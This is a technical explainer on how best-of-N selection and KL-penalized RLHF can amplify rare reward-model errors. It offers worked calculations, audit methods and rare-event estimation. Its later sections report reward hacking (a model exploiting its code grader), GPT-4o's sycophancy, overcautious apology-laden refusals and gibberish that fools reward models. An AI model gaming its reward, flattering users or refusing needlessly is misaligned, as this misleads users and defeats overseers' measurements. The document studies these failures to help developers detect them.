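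Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) report in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* that real reward models often show this pattern. For each of a set of mathematics and programming problems, they used six reward models to score 10,000 answers from a language model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers were often more spread out. They show that the first few samples help if a correct answer usually outscores a wrong one, while the result at large N depends on whether correct or wrong answers produce the more extreme scores.

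Let D be the lead of correct answers in average score, and let S be how much larger the standard deviation of the scores is for wrong answers than for correct ones. With Gaussian scores, Yano and colleagues estimate that wrong answers catch up at about

$$N^\star = e^{D^2/(2S^2)}.$$

Suppose the scores of correct answers have a standard deviation of 1 and average 2 points higher than those of wrong answers. N* is about 3,000 if the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5, and about 7 if it is 2. Pairwise ranking accuracy changes much less, from 87% to 81%.

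The formula is only a rough guide, and Yano and colleagues don't present it as the exact best N. If half the answers are correct, direct calculation for the first case shows that accuracy peaks at N = 24, less than a hundredth of the estimate. A developer who treated N* as a safe limit could choose an N far above the point where accuracy starts to fall.

The medication assistant has an extreme version of this problem, since its reward model misjudges only harmful answers and always scores them too high. Such failures may be uncommon. When Gui and colleagues tested real reward models, the highest-scored outputs were worse than average only in code generation.

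### Why a good curve at small N is weak evidence about large N

Suppose two reward models produce the same curve Q except in the top fraction δ of the ranking. Gui and colleagues prove that the average true rewards they produce under best-of-N differ by at most

$$(r_{\max}-r_{\min})\left(1-(1-\delta)^N\right) \le (r_{\max}-r_{\min})\,N\delta,$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible true rewards. The factor $1-(1-\delta)^N$ is the chance that at least one sample falls in the top fraction δ. Until N is near 1/δ, this seldom happens, and the defect has little effect on the average.

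In the running example δ is 0.00001, so the defect is barely noticeable until N approaches 100,000. At N = 64 it can change the average true reward by at most 0.00064. This is reassuring for a low-stakes deployment because it limits the average damage from any error this rare, including errors nobody has thought of. But the limit is proportional to the reward range. If the range extends down to −10,000, the limit rises to an average loss of 6.4 units per answer, more than six times the reward of the best ordinary answer.

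A developer also can't rule out a fall at larger N by plotting average true reward against N. Gui and colleagues prove that for any curve measured up to some largest N, there is another that looks practically the same up to that point and then falls. For example, steady improvement up to N = 1,000 is compatible with a serious defect in the top millionth of scores. If a small share of the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed and the rest are Gaussian, average true reward eventually returns to that of a random sample as N grows, and a smaller share only delays this.

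Increasing N therefore calls for a new safety assessment, even though the policy and the reward model stay the same. If the medication assistant's developers raised N from 64 to 10,000 because computing had become cheaper, the chance of a harmful answer would rise from 0.064% to 9.5%.

The same calculation can start from an acceptable rate of harm and find how often the base policy can produce harmful answers. For example, a rate of one in a billion keeps the total risk below 1% over ten million answers. If the reward model ranks harmful answers first, meeting that rate with best-of-64 requires the base policy to produce them at most about once in 64 billion samples. In the running example, it produces them 640,000 times as often.

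## Calculating the effect of training with a KL penalty

Best-of-N multiplies the probability of a harmful answer by at most N, but training with a KL penalty has no such fixed limit. The increase depends on how much the reward model overrates harmful answers, not only on how it ranks them. An exact formula gives the policy this training would reach if it optimized perfectly. Real training may stop well short of that policy and can also spread an error in ways the formula leaves out.

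### The best policy under the penalty

For a single prompt, the objective that Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give for RLHF is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\hat r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The policy that maximizes it multiplies each output's base probability by an exponential of its score:

$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}.$$

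Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving the formula for the score gives $\hat r(y) = \beta \ln(\pi_\beta(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)) + \beta \ln Z$. Substituting this into the objective leaves $\beta \ln Z$ minus β times the KL divergence of π from $\pi_\beta$. The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero when π equals $\pi_\beta$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi_\beta$ is the best policy.

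In the running example, harmful answers score 0.3 more than ordinary ones. The formula therefore multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by $e^{0.3/\beta}$.

| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of harmful answers | Expected number in ten million | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.02% | 2,000 | 0.0004 |
| 0.05 | 403 | 0.4% | 40,000 | 0.02 |
| 0.03 | 22,000 | 18% | 1.8 million | 1.6 |
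| 0.02 | 3.3 million | 97% | 9.7 million | 11 |

(A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural ones.)

The share of harmful answers rises abruptly as β falls. They are still a small minority at β = 0.05, reach one half at about β = 0.026, and are nearly all of the answers at β = 0.02. They reach one half when β equals their lead in score divided by the logarithm of the odds against them before training. Making them a hundred times rarer would lower that value of β only from 0.026 to 0.019. Halving their lead would lower it to 0.013, the same effect as making them 100,000 times rarer. Reducing how much the reward model overrates a bad output therefore helps far more here than making the output rarer.

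These values of β are meaningful only relative to the scale of the scores. If the developers doubled every score, they would have to double β to get the same policy.

As with best-of-N, users who ask about dosage would face a much higher rate of harmful answers if all of those answers came from the 1% of prompts on that topic. At β = 0.05, the best policy would give these users a harmful answer 29% of the time, while the overall rate would be about 0.3%.

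Tuning β for average quality doesn't solve the problem either. If the true rewards of ordinary answers are again spread evenly between 0.6 and 0.8, and the reward model scores them correctly, the average true reward peaks at about 0.756, when β is 0.04. At that setting, 0.74% of answers are harmful, or about 74,000 in ten million. Choosing N to maximize average true reward gave about 15,700 in ten million.

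### The small KL cost of rare harm

Developers often watch the KL divergence during training as a measure of how far the policy has moved. For harmful answers this measure is very weak. If their share rises from p to h and nothing else changes, the divergence is

$$h\ln\frac{h}{p} + (1-h)\ln\frac{1-h}{1-p}.$$

When the share of harmful answers rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, the first term of the KL divergence is 0.069 nats and the second is -0.010, for a total of about 0.06 nats. The total is small, despite the thousandfold increase in harm, because the first term multiplies the logarithm of the increase, 6.9, by the 1% share of answers that are harmful. The coverage coefficient uses the increase itself and rises from 1 to 11, which is one reason some methods penalize the chi-squared divergence instead.

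Policies with the same KL divergence can therefore give harmful answers at very different rates. Best-of-64 has a divergence of about 3.2 nats and gives harmful answers 0.064% of the time. A policy whose 3.2 nats came entirely from giving harmful answers more often would give them about a third of the time. To prove from the divergence alone that the rate of harmful answers had risen less than tenfold, a developer would need a divergence below about 0.00014 nats, which would rule out almost any useful training.

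Harmful changes are also hard to detect from the total divergence, because useful changes account for most of it. In the example with β = 0.04, harmful answers contribute only about 0.04 of the roughly 0.69 nats. A developer who estimates the divergence from a sample will miss even that contribution if the sample contains no harmful answers. Even if training had raised the harmful share a hundredfold, to 0.1%, a sample of 500 answers would contain none about 61% of the time.

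### When scores have no upper limit

Scores in the running example are at most 1, but many reward models can give scores of any size. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied what a KL penalty can guarantee in that case. Like Gui and colleagues, they write the score as the true utility plus an error.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$ as t grows. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the scores are heavy-tailed under the base policy, then for any target score and any positive KL limit, some policy has an average score above the target and a divergence below the limit.

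The proof constructs such a policy. Pick a very high score t, and raise the chance of scoring above t to c/t. The average score then rises by roughly c or more, since a fraction c/t of the outputs now score at least t. The cost is at most about

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{1}{P(\text{score}>t)},$$

where the probability is that of the base policy. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost goes to zero as t increases. Taking c = 1, which adds about a point to the average score, and computing the full divergence gives the following costs.

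| Chance of a score above t under the base policy | KL cost at t = 100 | KL cost at t = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/t³ (heavy-tailed) | 0.08 | 0.002 |
| $e^{-t}$ | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | 50 | 5,000 |

With the heavy tail, raising the average score by a given amount incurs a smaller KL penalty when the policy produces an enormous score very rarely than when it produces a large score more often. The formula for the best policy doesn't apply in this case, because Z is infinite for every β.

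A second theorem extends the result to language models. A model builds its output by appending tokens, and the reward depends only on the finished text, so the right token probabilities can produce any distribution over outputs.

As the divergence approaches zero, almost all of the policy's outputs are ones the base policy would have given. If true utility is light-tailed, average true utility therefore ends up no higher than the base policy's, even though the average score can be arbitrarily high. The paper calls this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

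The same paper also has a positive result. If utility has no upper limit, utility and error are both light-tailed, and the error is independent of utility, then the best policy's true utility grows without limit as β shrinks. The best-of-N results also depended on the type of error, with independent Gaussian errors as the favorable case.

Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward function would prevent catastrophic Goodhart. A bound stops a policy from reaching unlimited scores with almost no KL divergence, but it wouldn't protect the medication assistant, whose scores are already bounded. The best policy at β = 0.02 still gives harmful answers 97% of the time. Bounding the scores can also introduce an error when real outcomes are heavy-tailed. In the paper's example, a trading agent would lose any incentive to consider huge gains or losses.

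### Measurements of real reward models

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha, to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia-based model's scores on random tokens looked roughly Gaussian, as did Starling's scores on the generated texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that might have indicated a heavier tail.

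They also ran an automated search for token sequences that Starling overrated. If 1% of outputs had contained the best sequence, the KL divergence would have been 13.35 nats and the average score would have risen by less than 0.03. The sequence was so improbable under Llama that even this small share would have produced a large divergence, and its score wasn't high enough to make up for it.

This is fairly good evidence that the two models did not have the extreme tails that the theorem requires. We can infer much less from it about errors like the one in the running example, because a class of outputs with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would be missing from 16,000 samples about 85% of the time. The paper also acknowledges that the search covered only a tiny part of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences, and that light-tailed scores suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

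Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, report that widely used open reward models still often look approximately light-tailed on prompts like those they were trained on. They also trained a policy to attack a newer reward model directly, by searching for token patterns that need not make sense as text. Although the policy had a KL penalty throughout, the upper tail of the scores became heavier than a Gaussian's. The attacked model's scores kept rising, while a separate reward model's scores rose at first and then fell. A light tail measured before training may therefore not last, because training changes which outputs the reward model scores.

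In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues made the tail heavier by raising scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their signs. This doesn't change how outputs rank, so it wouldn't affect best-of-N. But during training with a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed.

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimated the tail of the scores separately for each of 500 prompts, using 1,024 responses per prompt, and found tails ranging from light to heavy. This doesn't contradict the earlier findings, because the paper uses "heavy" in a different sense. Its scores are bounded, and a heavy tail means that many responses score close to the maximum. A prompt on which only a few dangerous answers score that high therefore has a light tail.

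Gui and colleagues found few failures, but the public data they used had only 32 responses per prompt, too few to show what happens at 1 in 100,000.

### Why light tails aren't enough

The independence assumption is the weakest part of the positive result, and Kwa and colleagues say that it seems not to hold in practice. They think this explains the fall in quality that Gao and colleagues measured. Outputs with large errors may have features that the reward model scores highly but people don't like.

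Suppose, for example, that true utility follows a standard Gaussian. The reward model's scores for mediocre outputs, those with utility between −1 and 1, have a random error with a standard deviation of 2, and all other outputs are scored without error. Even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of utility, almost all outputs that score above 5 are mediocre. An output scored without error needs a utility above 5, which happens about 3 times in 10 million, whereas a mediocre output needs an error of only 4 to 6, depending on its utility.

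The negative result proves only that certain bad policies exist, and training may never find them. Kwa and colleagues think that if β is fixed, the score and the divergence will more likely both grow very large, and true utility might then rise too. They are more worried about the common practice of adjusting β to keep the divergence near a target. They support this concern with a toy model rather than a theorem. In the model, once the average score is high, a policy can raise it further without increasing the KL divergence by making its exploits more extreme and giving up some real quality.

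### What training has to find first

The formula for the best policy assumes that the optimizer has the score of every possible output, but in training it gets scores only for the outputs it samples. The dialogue experiments in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) sampled 8 responses to each of 64 prompts per training step, or 51,200 responses over the whole run. If 1 in 100,000 responses were harmful, a run of that size would contain 0.5 harmful responses on average, and about 60% of runs would contain none. The paper's summarization experiments used about a million responses, which would include about ten harmful ones on average.

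If a harmful answer appears in a group of eight, the training method compares each answer's score with the average of the other seven. The harmful answer gets an advantage of 0.3, and each ordinary one gets about −0.04. The update then makes the policy more likely to produce the harmful answer again. If harmful answers made up 0.4% of responses, a step with 512 responses would contain about two of them, and the policy would get this feedback almost continuously.

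Soft best-of-N, which involves no training, shows the effect of limited sampling. It draws N samples and returns one with probability proportional to $e^{\hat r/\beta}$. Hsu and colleagues explain that its target distribution is the KL-penalized optimum. With N = 64 and β = 0.05, it would return a harmful answer about 0.055% of the time, rather than 0.4%, because most sets of 64 samples don't contain one.

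This makes the 97% at β = 0.02 a poor forecast for a short training run. Proposition 2, the bound by Shang and colleagues on the influence of rare outputs, also suggests slow growth at first. The formula better describes where the incentives lead if optimization continues.

The calculation can also be too optimistic, because it treats every prompt separately. If the reward model overrates a habit on only one kind of prompt, the best policy shows more of it only on those prompts. In a real network, the habit can spread to other prompts, and harmful answers that resemble high-scoring ones can become more common even if training never samples them.

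The transition can be fast once training finds an exploit. In a coding experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model learned to exploit the program that graded its solutions, and its rate of reward hacking reached 49.8% without regularization. A stronger KL penalty suppressed the hacking, but mostly by preventing useful learning, and accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of the untrained model's.

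### Observed cases

Huang and colleagues describe a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy learned to apologize so persistently that training collapsed. They don't report how common apologies were beforehand, but an apology is an easy exploit to find, because a language model already apologizes now and then and can add an apology to almost any answer. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) lists similar examples, including overcautious refusals that begin with "I'm sorry" and needlessly long answers about Christmas and cacti.

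Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can make rare exploits more common. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a variant tuned with reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. *EvalSafetyGap* calls this comparison suggestive and warns against combining such rates across benchmarks, because they depend heavily on the task and on how researchers define an exploit.

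The best-documented case from a major laboratory is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually.

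The aggregate metrics had also looked good. Offline evaluations were generally positive, and in A/B tests, which compare versions of a model on small groups of users, people seemed to like the new one. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update based on the positive results. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout.

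The A/B tests were unlikely to catch this because they relied partly on the same kind of user approval that had helped cause the problem. The case is weaker evidence about very rare outputs, because OpenAI gives no figures for how common the behavior was before or after the update, and the behavior became common enough for the company to notice within days.

A later case at the same company was harmless but better measured. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how, starting with GPT-5.1, its models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in metaphors. While training the model for an optional "Nerdy" personality, the company had unknowingly given especially high rewards to metaphors involving creatures. The change did not show up as a drop in an evaluation score or a spike in a training metric. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions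 of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of these mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as everywhere else.

The other third of the mentions came from responses without that personality, even though the faulty reward applied only to Nerdy training. The Decoder reports that a feedback loop during training spread the habit to other modes. The formula implies that the error stays on the prompts where the reward model made it, and a developer who assumed this would have missed these mentions.

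## Testing how the reward model ranks its highest-scored outputs

OpenAI's aggregate metrics missed both the sycophancy and the goblins. Tests of a reward model can also miss problems if they average over ordinary outputs, because optimization favors the outputs with the highest scores. Developers can start with cheap public benchmarks and then label outputs from their own system. Finding failures too rare to appear among the labeled outputs requires other methods.

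### Ranking accuracy and harm-aware accuracy

Most benchmarks report some form of ranking accuracy. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) measures it on 1,865 prompts. In most of its categories, the reward model passes a case if it scores the one correct response above three worse ones, so random guessing passes about 25% of cases.

This score predicts the average results of best-of-N well. Across 113 reward models, it had a correlation of 0.87 with the performance of best-of-16 on tests of mathematics, coding and other skills. It predicted the results of training much less well. In experiments with 17 reward models, those that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Some of the top scorers helped little in training because they came from a different base model than the policy.

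Part of the problem is that ranking accuracy counts every mistake equally. Shang and colleagues propose a harm-aware version, based on their finding that training usually makes an output less likely if it scores below the policy's average. Each test case has a prompt $x$, a preferred output $y^+$ and one or more worse outputs $y_k^-$. The reward model passes if

$$\max_k \hat r(x,y_k^-) < \max\{\hat r(x,y^+),\, \bar V(x)\},$$

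where $\bar V(x)$ is an estimate of the policy's average score on that prompt. Suppose the average is 0.7 and the reward model gives the better answer 0.5 and the worse one 0.6. Ordinary accuracy counts this as a mistake, but harm-aware accuracy doesn't. If the worse answer scores 1.0, both count it.

Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, and used a separate reward model to stand in for the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing a reward model by harm-aware accuracy usually lost less of the possible gain. But the rank correlation, which would be 1 for a perfect prediction, stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Testing on RewardBench 2 predicted the results markedly worse than testing on examples from the training data, so developers should at least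 use their own prompts.

Another variant weights each test case by how likely the policy is to produce its outputs. This weighting didn't consistently help. It also discounts rare outputs only slightly, because it takes the 100th root of the probability of a 100-token answer. If one such answer is 100,000 times less likely than another, its weight is 11% lower.

Harm-aware accuracy would correctly count every misranked harmful answer in the running example as a mistake. But it is still an average over test cases, so on random pairs of the medication assistant's answers it would be 99.998%, the same as ordinary accuracy.

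### Safety benchmarks

A benchmark can address this rarity by deliberately including unsafe outputs. RewardBench 2 has 450 safety prompts, each with one response that correctly declines a request and three that comply. The leading reward models in mid-2025 ranked the correct refusal first on between 88.1% and 96.9% of these prompts, so even the best one ranked an unsafe response first on about 14. *Reward Auditor* (2025), which tests whether a reward model's judgments hold up under realistic changes to the text, found high risks for nearly all the models it tested on safety prompts.

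These prompts mostly test whether a reward model recognizes a request that an assistant should refuse, but the medication assistant's problem is bad advice in answer to a reasonable question. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, show how much these two problems can differ. They took the reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2 and fine-tuned it on 1,000 pairs of medical answers, with the harmful answer labeled as the better one. They made a second version the same way, using financial advice. Then they tested both versions on 799 new pairs from eight fields, in which the harmful advice was plausible and similar in length to the sound advice.

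| Reward model | Prefers harmful advice | RewardBench 2 safety | RewardBench 2 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 96.3% | 83.8% |
| After harmful medical pairs | 87.6% | 85.3% | 78.5% |
| After harmful financial pairs | 97.6% | 89.8% | 79.0% |

The financial version's safety score is higher than the 88.1% that Malik and colleagues report for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A developer who downloaded this reward model and had no original to compare it with would see nothing unusual. Puri and Prakash caused the damage on purpose, so their result is evidence of what a benchmark can miss, not of how often reward models are this bad. The original model's 0% is encouraging.

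Their control experiment is more worrying for ordinary developers because it used no harmful examples. They fine-tuned the same reward model to score the politer of two sound medical answers higher. The model then scored the harmful answer higher in 22% of the medical test pairs. Any fine-tuning of a reward model, even on harmless data, is therefore a reason to repeat its safety tests.

### Auditing the top of the ranking

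Gui and colleagues propose auditing the top of the ranking, where best-of-N selects its outputs. The audit estimates the curve Q, the average true reward at each position in the ranking, and uses the top-ranked end of that curve to limit N.

1. Draw K outputs for each of several hundred prompts and label the true quality of every one.
2. Sort each prompt's outputs by score, and average the labels at each rank across prompts.
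3. Subtract the average quality of all outputs from the average quality of the top slice. Gui and colleagues call the result the tail excess. With 32 outputs per prompt, they used the top four.
4. Do this on one half of the data. If the tail excess is negative, cap N at the value that gives the best average quality there. Otherwise leave N at K.
5. Check on the other half whether the cap improves quality, then swap the halves and repeat.

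No new sampling is necessary to find the best N, because one labeled pool gives the average for every N up to K. Suppose best-of-N draws N of the K outputs without replacement. The output at rank j, counting up from the lowest score, wins if the draw includes it and the other N − 1 outputs come from the j − 1 below it. The estimated average quality is therefore

$$\hat V(N) = \sum_{j=N}^{K} \frac{\binom{j-1}{N-1}}{\binom{K}{N}}\,\bar r_{(j)},$$

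where $\bar r_{(j)}$ is the average label at rank j.

Gui and colleagues ran the audit on public data with 32 responses per prompt from four language models. They tested each of 13 reward models on five tasks, which gave 65 combinations. The tail excess was negative in six of them, all on a set of Python programming problems. In the worst two cases, best-of-32 solved about 17 percentage points fewer problems than a single random sample. The highest-scored wrong programs looked more polished than other wrong programs. They were about 13% longer and more likely to have valid syntax and a written description of what the function does.

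The result also depended on which language model wrote the programs. One reward model's tail excess was +0.13 on programs by Llama 3 8B and −0.13 on programs by Claude 3 Haiku. An audit of one policy therefore doesn't apply to another, even with the same reward model.

In a more controlled experiment, they generated 256 answers to each of the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500 and scored them with four reward models. When the reward models were given both question and answer, accuracy never fell by a statistically significant amount as N grew. When one of them was given only the answer, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and was 0.06 lower at N = 256. The average correctness of its top 1% of answers fell from 0.054 above the overall average to 0.031 below it.

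The significant drop disappeared when Gui and colleagues replaced the question with a placeholder and kept the usual chat format, so the missing question doesn't fully explain the drop. In the failing condition, they had also formatted the answer as the user's message, which seems to have mattered. Developers should therefore audit the exact scoring code they plan to deploy, because a formatting error could make the ranking of the highest-scored outputs unreliable.

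### How the audit compares with ranking accuracy

The audit predicted where a cap on N would help about as well as ranking accuracy did. Gui and colleagues measured this with the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a randomly chosen case where a cap helps is rated riskier than a randomly chosen case where it doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5. The audit's tail excess scored 0.983 and ranking accuracy scored 0.972, a difference well within the margin of error. The researchers conclude that the audit complements ranking accuracy and doesn't replace it.

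Ranking accuracy did so well partly because the reward models with bad tails were bad at judging code in general, with ranking accuracy between 39% and 54% on the six failing combinations. The two measures can disagree when a reward model ranks outputs well overall and misranks only its highest-scored ones. In one of the paper's simulations, best-of-N got worse at large N even though ranking accuracy was 83%.

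The audit requires labels. A developer can compute the spread of the highest scores without them, but that measure had an area of only 0.355, which is worse than guessing. Kwa and colleagues measured whether scores are heavy-tailed, which can't show whether high-scored outputs are good.

The audit can miss bad outputs if the top slice is too wide. In Gans's example, the bad output makes up the top 2% of the ranking and good outputs fill the rest of the top eighth. That eighth has an average quality of 0.82, compared with 0.743 overall, so the tail excess is positive and the audit sets no cap. But best-of-32 has an average quality of only 0.66, worse than a random sample. Testing only the top 1/32 of outputs would have caught this. A sensible rule is to make the slice about 1/N wide for the largest N under consideration, although a narrower slice contains fewer labeled outputs and so gives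 a noisier estimate.

No practical slice is narrow enough for the medication assistant, because a pool of about 16,000 responses, the size of the public data for one task, would probably contain no harmful answers.

### How many samples it takes to rule out a rare harm

A developer who cares about harm can count harmful outputs instead of averaging quality. Suppose n independent outputs contain none. If the true rate of harm is p, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit,

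$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The original reward model in Puri and Prakash's study made no mistakes on 799 pairs, but its error rate on pairs like those could still be almost 0.4%. If a sample of n outputs contains one harmful output, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n.

| Rate to rule out | Outputs needed if none is harmful | Outputs needed if one is harmful |
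|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 474,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion |

At one minute per answer, labeling 300,000 answers would take 5,000 hours. The last row gives the rate that keeps the total risk below 1% over the deployment's ten million answers. Verifying that rate this way would take 300 times that many answers.

A system also has to be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true rate were 1 in 200,000, half the limit in the second row, it would give 300,000 answers without a harmful one only 22% of the time. At 1 in a million, it would pass 74% of the time.

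The tested outputs must come from the optimized policy. Suppose the base policy gives a harmful answer once in a million outputs and passes a test that certifies a rate of at most 1 in 100,000. Training with a KL penalty at β = 0.05 could multiply the odds of that answer by about 400, as in the running example, which would raise its rate to 40 times the certified limit. For best-of-64, testing the base policy is at least possible, since selection multiplies any probability by at most 64. But the developer would have to label 19.2 million base outputs to certify a rate of 1 in 100,000 after selection. Running best-of-64 and labeling only the winners requires the same 19.2 million samples but only 300,000 labels.

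The labels must also be correct. If reviewers miss a fifth of harmful answers at random, the developer needs 375,000 answers instead of 300,000. If fluent wording leads reviewers to miss nine in ten, the developer needs 3 million. False alarms are less of a problem because a second reviewer can check them. At a rate of one per thousand, there would be about 300 false alarms among 300,000 answers.

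Drawing many outputs for the same prompt doesn't give independent evidence about other prompts. If only some questions ever lead to a harmful answer, 32 answers to each of 500 questions count as little more than 500 samples. A random sample also gives less evidence about small groups of users. If 1% of questions are about dosage, a sample of 300,000 contains only about 3,000 of them. Finding no harm in the sample would rule out a rate above 1 in 100,000 overall, but only a rate above 1 in 1,000 for users asking about dosage.

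A developer can save labels by using a larger N in the test than in deployment. At N = 1,000, a harmful class with a probability of 1 in 100,000 wins about 1% of the time if the reward model ranks it first. A developer could run best-of-1,000 on 300 prompts and label only the 300 winners, a thousandth of the answers sampled. If harmful answers were equally common on every prompt, finding none among the winners would rule out a top-ranked harmful class with that probability. However, this test could miss harmful answers at the 99th percentile of scores, which are a danger at N = 64 but almost never win at N = 1,000. It should therefore supplement a test at the deployed N.

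A pool of outputs cannot show what happens when N exceeds the pool's size, so Gui and colleagues advise never extrapolating a rising curve beyond that size.

### Searching for overscored outputs

Random sampling is an inefficient way to find a flaw, so testers can also search for outputs that a reward model scores too highly. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) automated this search in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*. Their main target was the reward model that came first on RewardBench 2, which Puri and Prakash fine-tuned.

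The search found text that any human reader would recognize as gibberish but that the reward model rated above good answers. In two versions of the experiment, 97.6% and 100% of the gibberish responses outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. They averaged about 34 and 44, compared with 17 for GPT-5. Random gibberish scored about −3, so the reward model overrates only some gibberish, which optimization can find.

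The experiment is evidence about what strong optimization without a penalty could eventually find, but we can infer little from it about how often a deployed system would produce such text. A base policy that writes normal English would almost never generate it, so best-of-N would have none to select. A KL penalty, which the search did not use, would also discourage it.

For the medication assistant, it would be more useful to search among fluent answers that the base policy could plausibly write. Pharmacists could write dangerous answers in the assistant's usual style, and the developers could check how many of them outscore its correct answers. Finding even one that does proves that the flaw exists and gives the developers an example to correct. A failed search is weaker evidence, because the testers may have looked in the wrong place. Neither outcome gives the probability that developers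 need to calculate the expected number of harmful answers.

### Estimating small probabilities with fewer samples

Importance sampling can estimate the probability of a rare event with far fewer samples than simple counting. It oversamples the cases a tester suspects are harmful, then gives each one less weight to compensate. If a tester makes dosage questions 100 times as common as in real use, each harmful answer to a dosage question counts as a hundredth of a case. The method works well only if the tester knows roughly which questions lead to harmful answers.

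Subset simulation breaks a rare event into a chain of more likely steps. An event with a probability of 1 in 100,000 might be split into five steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10, and a few thousand samples could be enough to estimate all five probabilities. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *SCARCE* that the classical version needs a hand-made measure of how close each case is to the event. *SCARCE* instead builds on embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent text. Slides for *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) report that a related method, borrowed from statistical physics, was 100 million times more efficient than direct sampling at finding rare, unwanted completions.

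In principle, a tester could use the reward model's own score for this audit, generating outputs in the top 10% of scores, then in the top 10% of those, and so on. After five steps, only the top 1 in 100,000 would remain. In the running example, all of these outputs are harmful, so labeling a few dozen would reveal the problem. It is difficult to keep the outputs varied at each step, because the search can get stuck on one kind of high-scoring answer.

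### Estimating a probability without finding an example

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from a network's internal structure, without finding an input that causes one. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives a simplified example. Suppose a catastrophe requires 20 internal features of the model to be active at once, and each is active on 1 input in 100. If the features activate independently, the probability that all 20 are active is $(1/100)^{20} = 10^{-40}$, which is too small to measure by sampling. But this estimate depends heavily on independence. If a shared cause activated all 20 features on one input in a million, the true probability would be at least $10^{-6}$.

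To apply the idea to a whole network, ARC describes the distribution of activations in one layer, for instance by a mean and a covariance matrix, and uses that to calculate the distribution in the next layer. The calculation continues to the final output, where a catastrophe detector, itself a neural network, classifies whether the model's action would be catastrophic. ARC acknowledged it didn't know how to build a detector with the necessary properties.

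Early results were mixed. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared methods that use a network's internals with importance sampling on small language models. According to the talk *Low probability estimation*, these methods beat naive sampling, but ARC reported that they hadn't surpassed importance sampling.

ARC then chose a more concrete goal, described in *ARC progress update* (Eric, 2025): to outperform random sampling at understanding what a network will output. The latest results, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), achieve this for simple networks with random weights and random inputs. The method tracks cumulants, a series of numbers that begins with the mean and covariance and then measures how far a distribution departs from a bell curve. For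 a network with n units in each layer, it reaches a given accuracy about n times faster than sampling when n is large and the target error is small enough. In tests with 256 units per layer, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation that sampling did.

The advantage is greater for rare events. Sampling N times gives almost no information about probabilities far below 1/N. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, with a similar amount of computation, the new method sometimes estimates probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N with an error under 30%. In the best cases, the computation needed for 1,000 samples could be enough to estimate a probability of 1 in 100,000.

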